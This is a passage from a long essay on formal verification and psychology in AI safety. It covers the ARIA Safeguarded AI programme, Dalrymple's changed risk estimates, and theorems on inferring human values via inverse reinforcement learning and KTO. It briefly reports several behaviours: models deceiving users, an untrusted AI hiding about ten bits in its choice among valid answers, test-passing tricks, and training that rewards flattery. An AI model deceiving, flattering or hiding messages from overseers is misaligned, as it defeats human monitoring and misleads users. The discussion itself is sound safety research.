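Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify whatever already exists. He also clarified that a biosafety board, not a computer, would decide which DNA sequences are harmless, and the proof would show that no AI could make a DNA synthesiser produce anything the board hadn't approved. This is a much more plausible use of proof, but it leaves the hardest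 judgement to the board, and the proof would still hold if the board were wrong about a sequence.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that designing for verification would be enough even for software. A programmer can prove that a program is free of certain memory errors, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown fault in an old database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every way the program could affect other systems, including ways nobody has discovered.

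When another participant asked whether Omohundro thought he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. He wanted software without security holes, unbreakable cryptography, hardware that leaks no signals, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. The participant considered this a useful supplement to alignment but not a substitute, because a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly liked the idea of using AI to build verified tools, but said it was "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

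The last item on Omohundro's list differs from the others because proving that a social mechanism resists manipulation requires first specifying what manipulation does to people, whereas cryptographers can define an attack by what an adversary computes.

### Safeguarded AI

The most expensive test of these ideas is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. David Dalrymple, who also led the work on guaranteed safe AI, was the programme's first director and set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

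Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that held across an infinite range of starting conditions, because tests cover only some cases. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. The programme would end by demonstrating a verified system that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

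Dalrymple also had a political aim. He modelled AI development as a game between powerful players, each of whom could agree to use the most capable systems only with quantitative safety guarantees. Under his assumptions, cooperation was a rational choice if the research would take less than 15 years and the restricted systems would meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted ones. A successful demonstration might persuade the players that both conditions held.

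Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It kept the aim of making formal verification far more powerful but changed much of the rest.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper workflow for deploying AI | Open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs |
| Machine learning | One large team to adapt advanced AI models | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to the tools |
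| First applications | Physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Hoped-for wider effect | International agreement to use powerful AI only with guarantees | A society better able to withstand AI-related harm |

Ammann's two reasons were that AI had advanced faster than the programme expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Dalrymple had explained the first in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Shortly before applications closed for the machine-learning funding, he told colleagues that he would probably not select anyone, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA stopped the competition after its chief technology officer asked whether they could.

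ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of work on physical systems. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that must pass through it. If anyone can download a dangerous model, verified defences are more useful than a verified way to deploy AI.

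The programme changed course because of outside events, not because a safety proof failed, and it still has until the end of 2027. But ARIA has set aside its original plan for testing the central claim it made in 2024, that a verified AI controller could outperform an unverified one in an important physical system. The programme's best precedent is still older work on software. Ammann cites a project by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carried people.

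In the new thesis, Ammann also acknowledges that as AI agents write more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People have to check these themselves, so the programme funds tools that show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In 2024, Dalrymple had already required teams of people to audit the world models. AI has since reduced the labour of the other steps, so the audit is now a larger part of the work.

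Ammann names psychology among the fields that could help people decide which risks are acceptable and combine conflicting preferences. Even modelling a supply chain requires some of this work. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry while developing mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. Interviewers can discover facts that no mathematician could deduce. For instance, a warehouse manager may keep an unofficial reserve, and a proof about shortages that omitted it would rest on an inaccurate model of the warehouse.

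Ammann also concedes part of Dickson's point about matching proofs to machines. She writes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them, and she lists this as unfinished research. She also says that how much AI agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she does not assume they will be honest assistants.

### Why Dalrymple became less worried

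In January 2026, while still the programme's director, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, for reasons that had little to do with proofs. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the new figure applies even if researchers make no further progress on alignment.

In the conversation *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Dalrymple (known as davidad) told the interviewer Vals that in 2012 he wasn't worried, because he expected highly intelligent minds to be drawn towards good values. AlphaGo's 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol suggested to him that a machine could become a formidable strategist without acquiring any wisdom. Language models then moved him partway back to his earlier view. He now thinks that strategic and moral abilities can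 exist separately, but that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability happens to involve learning almost every human concept.

Dalrymple thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to specify rewards that led to good values if developers trained a network from random weights by reward alone. Pre-training on human writing gives the network an enormous amount of information about what people mean by goodness before reward training begins. He therefore believes that current models are "in the right basin", meaning that their values will probably get better as they improve themselves and their successors. Like the earlier proposal about repeated corrections, this assumes that the models want to improve in that direction.

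Dalrymple got much of his evidence by talking to the models. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models had grasped what it means to be good, and no longer merely mirrored human values. He conceded that existing benchmarks do not capture this well, but thought that people with more than a thousand hours of experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He acknowledged that models still often try to deceive their users, and compared them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam.

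Alfour thought there was no single concept of goodness for the models to find. He argued that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone words the question, and that each user tends to draw out answers that resemble their own psychology. He also warned that people who have long conversations with a model get used to how it talks and start to treat it as an authority. He thought intelligence gave them almost no protection against this.

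Dalrymple himself has advised against relying on his conviction. His estimate fell from above 70 per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent by July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He says there that his evidence is so empirical that he can't transfer it to anyone else. The introduction, by an AI model called Fable 5, describes a deeper difficulty. Fable's agreement with Dalrymple would be expected whether models have learned something real about goodness or have learned to reproduce whatever wise-sounding people approve of.

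So a leading advocate of proof changed his mind mainly through a kind of informal psychology, judging character from conversation. A psychologist would want to know whether other experienced judges independently reach the same verdict, and whether their verdicts predict how models behave afterwards. Without such checks, his change of view is evidence of what a well-informed person finds convincing, but weak evidence of how the models would act with much greater power. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to break down once they are.

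The argument about pre-training is easier to assess than the impressions, because researchers can experiment with a model's pre-training data and its later training. Dalrymple has not given up on formal methods. He remains the programme's technical adviser, and The Cognitive Revolution reports his estimate that between 5 and 12 per cent of the economy could eventually run on provably unique solutions.

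Dalrymple wants a specification to allow only one answer, because an untrusted AI could hide a message in its choice among several. If 1,024 answers satisfy the specification, the choice can carry ten bits of information. He would add tie-breaking rules, perhaps fifty, until only one answer was left. The method suits problems that people can specify completely, which he estimates make up a small part of the economy.

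### When proofs become cheap

Herd and Dickson wrote when machine-checked proofs were still slow and expensive. Omohundro expected this to change, and told Dickson that several experts thought AI would reach doctoral level at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since gone well past that level. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how tightly waves can concentrate. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed a day later.

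A mathematician can use a Lean proof to establish that a theorem is true without following the argument, as long as they trust Lean's checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Specialists could check the statement for local smoothing because they had agreed on it for decades. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a statement of the theorem they want, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't give them one.

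Proofs that take little effort remove one objection to formal methods. A researcher can now try a specification, see what follows from it and revise it many times, whereas a single attempt might once have taken years. ARIA also values proof checkers because an AI system trained on ordinary software tests can learn tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem. Far fewer such tricks would get past a proof checker, though the system could still exploit a gap in the specification.

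People may also stop understanding what they have proved. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and they now require a video in which an author explains the work. A theorem in pure mathematics is true whether or not its author understands it, but in a safety case somebody has to know which assumptions the proof used in order to notice when one stops being true.

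Some mathematicians are moving towards this part of the problem. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman was worried about extinction and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined its scientific advisory panel.

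Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than a better theoretical foundation. Gowers defends the effort by arguing that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That might justify the work even if success is unlikely, but nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve such a reduction. The institute is too new to have a record of results.

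### A grid controller and its operator

An electricity grid, one of ARIA's original examples, shows how far a specification can go without psychology. In Britain the current alternates at about 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz. The frequency falls when consumers take more power than generators supply, and rises when they take less. Suppose engineers want to prove that an AI controller always keeps it between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. With f(t) for the frequency at time t, the specification is:

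49.5 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5, for every time t and every disturbance in an agreed set.

The world model can start from a standard equation. If the spinning generators store energy E, and supply falls short of demand by a power P, the frequency f falls at about f × P / 2E. If a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy suddenly loses a one-gigawatt power station, the frequency starts to fall by 50 × 1 / 400, or 0.125 hertz per second, and at that rate would reach the lower limit in about four seconds. If the controller brings in replacement power at a steady rate over T seconds, the total drop is about 0.125 × T / 2. The controller therefore has at most eight seconds to replace the whole gigawatt.

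A real grid has many more parts, and the controller might be a neural network, but engineers know what a proof would look like. One method uses a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid, negative for permitted starting states and positive for unsafe ones. If engineers prove that this number can never rise from negative to positive, the grid never becomes unsafe within the model. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a small, trusted program can then check it.

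Psychology plays only a minor part in this proof, through the agreed set of disturbances. For example, millions of people may switch on their kettles at half-time in a football match, and engineers must allow for a large enough surge. They can estimate its size from records of past demand, without a psychological theory of the behaviour behind it.

Suppose the controller also advises a human operator, and the engineers add a requirement that it never mislead the operator. A proof would have to define several terms in this requirement.

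| Term | What engineers can define directly | What requires a theory of human belief |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Everything on the screen | Which parts the operator notices |
| Truth | The state of the grid in the world model | Nothing |
| The operator's belief | Answers to questions and actions taken | What those answers and actions reveal about the belief |
| Mislead | A displayed figure that differs from the measured one | How a message changes what the operator believes |
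| Never | Every state of the grid and every message | Every way an operator might interpret a message |

The engineers could replace the rule with one they know how to prove, that every figure on the screen must match the measurement to within 0.01 hertz. But a controller can satisfy this rule and still mislead. Suppose it has used nearly all the reserve power to hold the frequency steady, and the screen truthfully reads "Frequency 49.9 Hz, within limits". An operator may conclude that all is well, even though losing one more power station would cause a blackout.

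Mathematicians can go further if they assume an ideal operator who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Say the operator starts with a 10 per cent probability that reserves are too low. The message "within limits" always appears when reserves are adequate, and 95 per cent of the time when they aren't. An ideal operator who knows this will lower the probability of a shortage only to about 9.5 per cent, because the message is almost as likely in a shortage as otherwise. A real operator who takes the message as an all-clear might lower it to 1 per cent, and so be badly misinformed by a true message from the controller.

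A general theorem shows that an ideal operator, judging by their own probabilities and standard measures of accuracy, can't expect a message to make their beliefs less accurate. This is useful for a control room only to the extent that people there reason in this way at four in the morning, with dozens of other alarms on the screen. The engineers could instead require the proof to succeed for every operator in a wide set, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for pedestrians. But if the set includes people who draw the wrong conclusion from any message, no controller that sends messages will pass.

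A more practical requirement might be that the screen show the remaining reserve, in red, whenever it falls below one gigawatt. Engineers could prove that the controller always does this. To find out whether the red figure stops operators from being misled, they would have to show it to some operators and test what they believe.

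## What mathematics proves about inferring values from behaviour

An operator's beliefs are hard to specify, and people's values are harder still. One hope is that an AI system could infer those values from what people do, so that nobody has to write them down. This inference needs a formula for how people turn wants into actions, so theorems about it have claims about psychology as premises. Mathematicians can then work out what follows if a premise is true, slightly false or missing.

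### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem formally in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted a possible model of human and animal learning and a way to obtain reward functions for artificial agents. Engineers have since used the method to guide self-driving cars in surroundings where no human had demonstrated the driving.

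Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate behaviour from using it to find out what a person really wants. An engineer who only wants a car to imitate a good driver can accept any reward function that reproduces the driving. For alignment, the second use matters, and there a wrong reward function can do harm even if it predicts everything the person does, because the AI will use it to choose its own actions.

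The most common formula for human choice is the Boltzmann rule, which treats people as rational but noisy:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)), with the sum over every available action b.

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s if they act as well as possible from then on. The number β measures how reliably they pick better actions. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

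Suppose a shopper with a β of 1 buys an apple on 73 per cent of days and a pear on the rest. With two options, β times the difference in value equals ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, so an apple is worth one unit more than a pear. An observer can't tell whether the fruits are worth 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. An observer who doesn't know β also can't tell whether the difference is 1 and β is 1, or the difference is 2 and β is one half. This ambiguity is harmless because every version ranks the apple above the pear.

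### Wants and the way people act on them

The Boltzmann rule assumes that people's mistakes are random, but psychologists have found many that are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An observer who takes such a mistake for a deliberate choice will infer a want that the person doesn't have. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer can't infer both people's mistakes and their wants from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

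Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is π, a pair (p, R) fits the person when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

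Every possible reward function R fits a person's policy π, because R can be paired with a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but the result has a serious consequence for a cautious AI. Whatever policy the AI adopts, its loss under some reward function that fits the person is at least half the worst possible loss.

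Scientists often face this kind of ambiguity, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But adding a few lines of code to a program for π is enough to produce any of three absurd pairs, so these are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

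| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person hates everything they do and never fails to do it |

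The trick in the last row also works on a true description of the person. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. Suppose a father loves his children and sometimes loses his temper. The negated description says that he hates his children and is very bad at acting on it, and it predicts exactly the same behaviour. It adds only two minus signs, so it is hardly more complex than the true description.

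The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. The argument therefore needs a reasonable language, in which operations such as negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Much of their evidence for this is psychological. A faithful planner would have to reproduce, for example, the way irrelevant numbers affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their earlier selves, about which choices are rational. Psychology therefore supports the conjecture, though the argument from the negated twin doesn't depend on it.

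People still routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An AI would need such assumptions too. Psychologists could discover which ones people make, but, as in the dispute over Greene's brain scans, that wouldn't show that they are right.

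Looking inside a person's mind might help more than watching them. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and Bob can beat it only with four tens. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the tens. The two motives lead to the same action through different calculations, so an observer who could follow her calculation could tell them apart. But the observer would have to know what each part of the calculation stood for. Asking Alice doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about her honesty and self-knowledge.

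### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

Suppose a person takes $10 today rather than $15 tomorrow. They may discount steadily, so that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.6. Or they may have a present bias, so that any reward after today counts for 0.6 of its value, however long the delay. In both cases $15 tomorrow is worth $9 today, which is less than $10. To tell the two explanations apart, a psychologist would suggest moving both options back a day.

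| Explanation | 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting | 10 against 9: takes the 10 | 6 against 5.4: takes the 10 |
| Present bias | 10 against 9: takes the 10 | 6 against 9: takes the 15 |
| Negated twin of steady discounting | −10 against −9: takes the 10 | −6 against −5.4: takes the 10 |
| Negated twin of present bias | −10 against −9: takes the 10 | −6 against −9: takes the 15 |

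The new question distinguishes steady discounting from present bias, which matters for an AI that manages the person's savings. A steady discounter chooses the 10 whenever they are asked. A person with a present bias chooses the 15 in advance but later switches to the 10, so they might be grateful to an AI that held them to their earlier choice, or they might resent it. Their choices show that their preferences conflict, but not which one the AI should follow.

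No further question can distinguish either person from their negated twin, who dislikes money and always picks whatever seems worst. Offered 100 or 1, the twin will take the 100 for the same reason it took the 10. Everybody rejects this explanation because they assume that people mostly try to get what they want. No psychologist would publish such an obvious assumption, but a computer program lacks it unless somebody adds it.

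The person's beliefs are hidden as well. Someone with perfect patience would also take the 10 today if they thought there was only a 60 per cent chance of receiving tomorrow's money. AI systems present a similar ambiguity, because an observer can't tell from behaviour exactly how an AI represents the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an AI might do in new conditions under any representation that fits its observed behaviour.

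Psychologists often describe human impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), using k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

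A hyperbolic discounter may want to join a gym and exercise, but prefer to go home when the time comes. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway, while a naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees the change of mind and never joins, so an observer who saw them walk past the gym might wrongly conclude that they didn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate proved that even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter generally leaves the reward function too ambiguous to determine the best policy for someone who discounts at a constant rate, the only kind of discounting that never produces such reversals. Hyperbolic discounting is more realistic, but assuming it doesn't give an AI enough information to make consistent plans on the person's behalf.

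### The cost of a wrong assumption

Some errors in the assumed formula are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that an observer who uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong β will still rank all policies correctly. If the observer only needs to know which policy is best, the person may depart from the rule in many other ways, provided they choose the best action in each situation more often than any other. Psychologists would have little to establish in that case, but someone with a strong present bias may not meet this condition. If the observer instead assumes that people always act optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe.

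Errors about discounting are more dangerous. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to fall within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they describe as very large. Even a tiny mistake about what actions lead to has the same effect.

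A loan gives some idea of why. A person receives 900 today and must repay 1,000 tomorrow. With a daily discount factor of 0.90, the repayment is worth 900 today, so the loan doesn't affect what the person does. With a factor of 0.91, the loan costs them 10, and a loan a thousand times larger costs them 10,000. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 can add rewards with this structure to the inferred reward function, or remove them, without changing the behaviour it predicts. If the true factor is 0.91, the same rewards might outweigh everything else the person wants.

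Psychologists can't supply the exact discount factor. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, even before allowing for findings that fail to replicate. Small errors in observing behaviour could also reverse the inferred ranking, because a shopper who buys apples 50.1 per cent of the time slightly prefers apples, while one who buys them 49.9 per cent of the time slightly prefers pears.

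Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved both a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one. The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose reward function is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by making the behaviour differ from the model only at the exact actions the observer recorded, a coincidence they think unlikely in practice.

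The optimistic theorem bounds the average squared error in the inferred reward:

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × D.

D measures how far the person's behaviour diverges from the model in the situations they actually encounter. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises. If the assumption holds, a psychologist who halves D also halves the bound, so better models of people lead to better guarantees.

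Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and then with ten real people playing the game Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a copy of the players' behaviour. This is encouraging, but the only thing to infer was the position of the landing pad, and nobody has such an accurate copy of how people act on their deeper values.

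The optimistic theorem implies that a small error about discounting causes a small error in the reward. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data fit only one reward function, which rules out additions like the loan, and they measure error by the numerical distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely single out one reward function, and that two numerically close functions can rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, and they warn that anyone relying on the bound there could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it.

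So the worst cases matter only if people might have the reward functions that produce them. It seems unlikely that people's reward functions contain enormous terms that almost cancel out, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such functions might avoid some of their negative results. But whoever excludes them must be sure that the person's true reward function isn't among them, and this is a judgement about people.

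### Learning people's mistakes

Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result if some outside information fixes the rewards. For example, an observer who assumes that chess players want to win can learn how they plan from their losing moves. If the observer also assumes that the players plan in a similar way elsewhere, the observer can then interpret their other choices.

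In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues studied how to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Psychologists have some of that knowledge. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate agree that findings from psychology can make the assumed model more accurate, but they don't think all its errors will ever be removed, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

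Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. A shopper who always buys the better fruit shows which one they prefer but not by how much. If the shopper sometimes picks the wrong one, the frequency of these mistakes shows how strong the preference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and told the learning system which bias each one had. Some biases made the inference worse than it would have been with a perfectly rational person, and others made it better.

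They then had the system assume Boltzmann noise for everybody. This did far more damage than the biases had. In one case, a simulated person who could see only four steps ahead walked towards a reward near the bottom of a grid, because a reward at the top was out of sight. The system inferred that the bottom reward couldn't be much smaller than the top one. This is good evidence that a correct psychological model is valuable. But the experimenters knew exactly what the biases were because they had created them, and nobody knows a real person's biases that well.

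Another assumption is that people who prefer one situation to another are comparing the direct rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a system built on this assumption can learn to pursue a means as if it were an end. Suppose being at home is worth 0, standing in a restaurant queue −1 and eating the meal 10. Most people would rather be in the queue than at home, because the queue leads to the meal, but the system takes this preference to mean that the queue itself is more rewarding. If an attempt to leave home succeeds one time in ten, the best policy in this example averages a reward of 0.75 per step, while the learned policy stays in the queue forever and averages −1.

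In a related philosophical criticism, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a person's overall preferences between outcomes, then treats those preferences as the psychological rewards that produced them. The method also loses information about which values serve other values. Psychologists might be able to recover that information by asking people why they want things.

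Recent theorems weaken some of the older assumptions about people but still rely on assumptions. Most earlier work assumed that a person's behaviour stays the same over time, while *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for someone who is still learning the task. The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still hold, with larger constants, if a reward function close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the task or more erratic than the system assumes, but not the negated twin, whose reward function is the reverse of the true one.

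*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the error a system makes in reproducing a person's behaviour. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of observations grows. The other part depends on how badly the assumed model fits the person, and more data doesn't reduce it. Because the bound is on error in reproducing behaviour, a small error doesn't establish that the system has found the right reward function.

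Another approach is to add a fact about the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that an observer can identify the reward function exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation. Doing nothing might be such a policy. But it would then be worth zero to the person's negated twin as well, so the observer still has to assume that the person isn't trying to do badly.

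Mathematicians have therefore proved that a system needs assumptions about people before it can learn their values, and in many cases they have calculated how much error results when those assumptions are wrong. Psychologists could not have found either result through experiments, because the theorems cover every possible person and unlimited data. But mathematicians could not have deduced how people actually discount the future or what they mean when they compare two situations. The results also give psychologists some guidance about where accuracy matters, since an error in β may be harmless while an equally small error in the discount factor may not be. Even a very accurate model of people would raise a concern, because a machine could use it to manipulate them.

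### A theory of gambles as a training method

Psychology can also supply a formula that engineers use because it works, whether or not it describes the people concerned. The best-known example comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and their sensitivity diminishes as the gain or loss grows. They are also loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than an equal gain. With typical values from experiments on money, the formula is:

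value of a gain of x = x^0.88, and value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88.

A gain of 100 is therefore worth about 58, and a loss of 100 about −129.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted this formula to train language models, a method they called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The usual alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. It assumes that people choose between the two replies by what amounts to the Boltzmann rule. KTO needs only single replies labelled good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these labels are cheaper and easier to collect.

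For each reply, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply has become since training began. It compares r with a reference point z, which reflects how far the model has drifted overall. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, the value of a reply is:

- λ_good × σ(β(r − z)) for a good reply
- λ_bad × σ(β(z − r)) for a bad reply

Training adjusts the model to increase the average value. The number β now controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λ weights control how much good and bad replies count.

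Ethayarajh and colleagues left out much of the original psychology. They replaced the power of 0.88 with the S-shaped curve because the power made training unstable. They omitted the part of prospect theory about how people misjudge probabilities, and they set both λ weights to 1 by default, which turns loss aversion off. Only the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity on either side of it remain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from one model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

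| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO without diminishing sensitivity | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad replies counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The features that Ethayarajh and colleagues kept from prospect theory clearly helped. But counting bad replies double, which is close to the loss aversion that Kahneman and Tversky measured in people, made the model worse on both tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good replies 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, though they suggest that giving bad replies more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

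KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models with one billion to 30 billion parameters. For one model, KTO still did better than DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues had discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. They had expected KTO to need more data to make up for its simpler labels, so they were surprised that it did as well on the same data. One explanation they offer is that KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may have the wrong label.

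None of this shows that KTO learns what people value. The tests measured whether replies were correct and whether judges, usually another language model, preferred them. Kahneman and Tversky's participants evaluated sums of money, whereas KTO applies the curve to changes in a reply's probability, which users never see. KTO also treats whatever people approve of as desirable, so if they approve of flattery, it will train a model to flatter them. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that two reward functions can predict the same preferences between replies and still imply different values under a formula like theirs. They also concluded that no single training formula of this kind is best for every purpose.

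KTO has since become a standard option. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it alongside DPO. *MR-Align* (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factual, and *ToolRec* (2026) used it to improve the suggestions of an on-device assistant. Its main attraction is usually that it works with unpaired labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still introduces KTO with the idea that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but gives both a default weight of 1. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), an experimental comparison of what models learn from preference data, also weighted them equally.

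## Whether AI systems that model people are harder to trust

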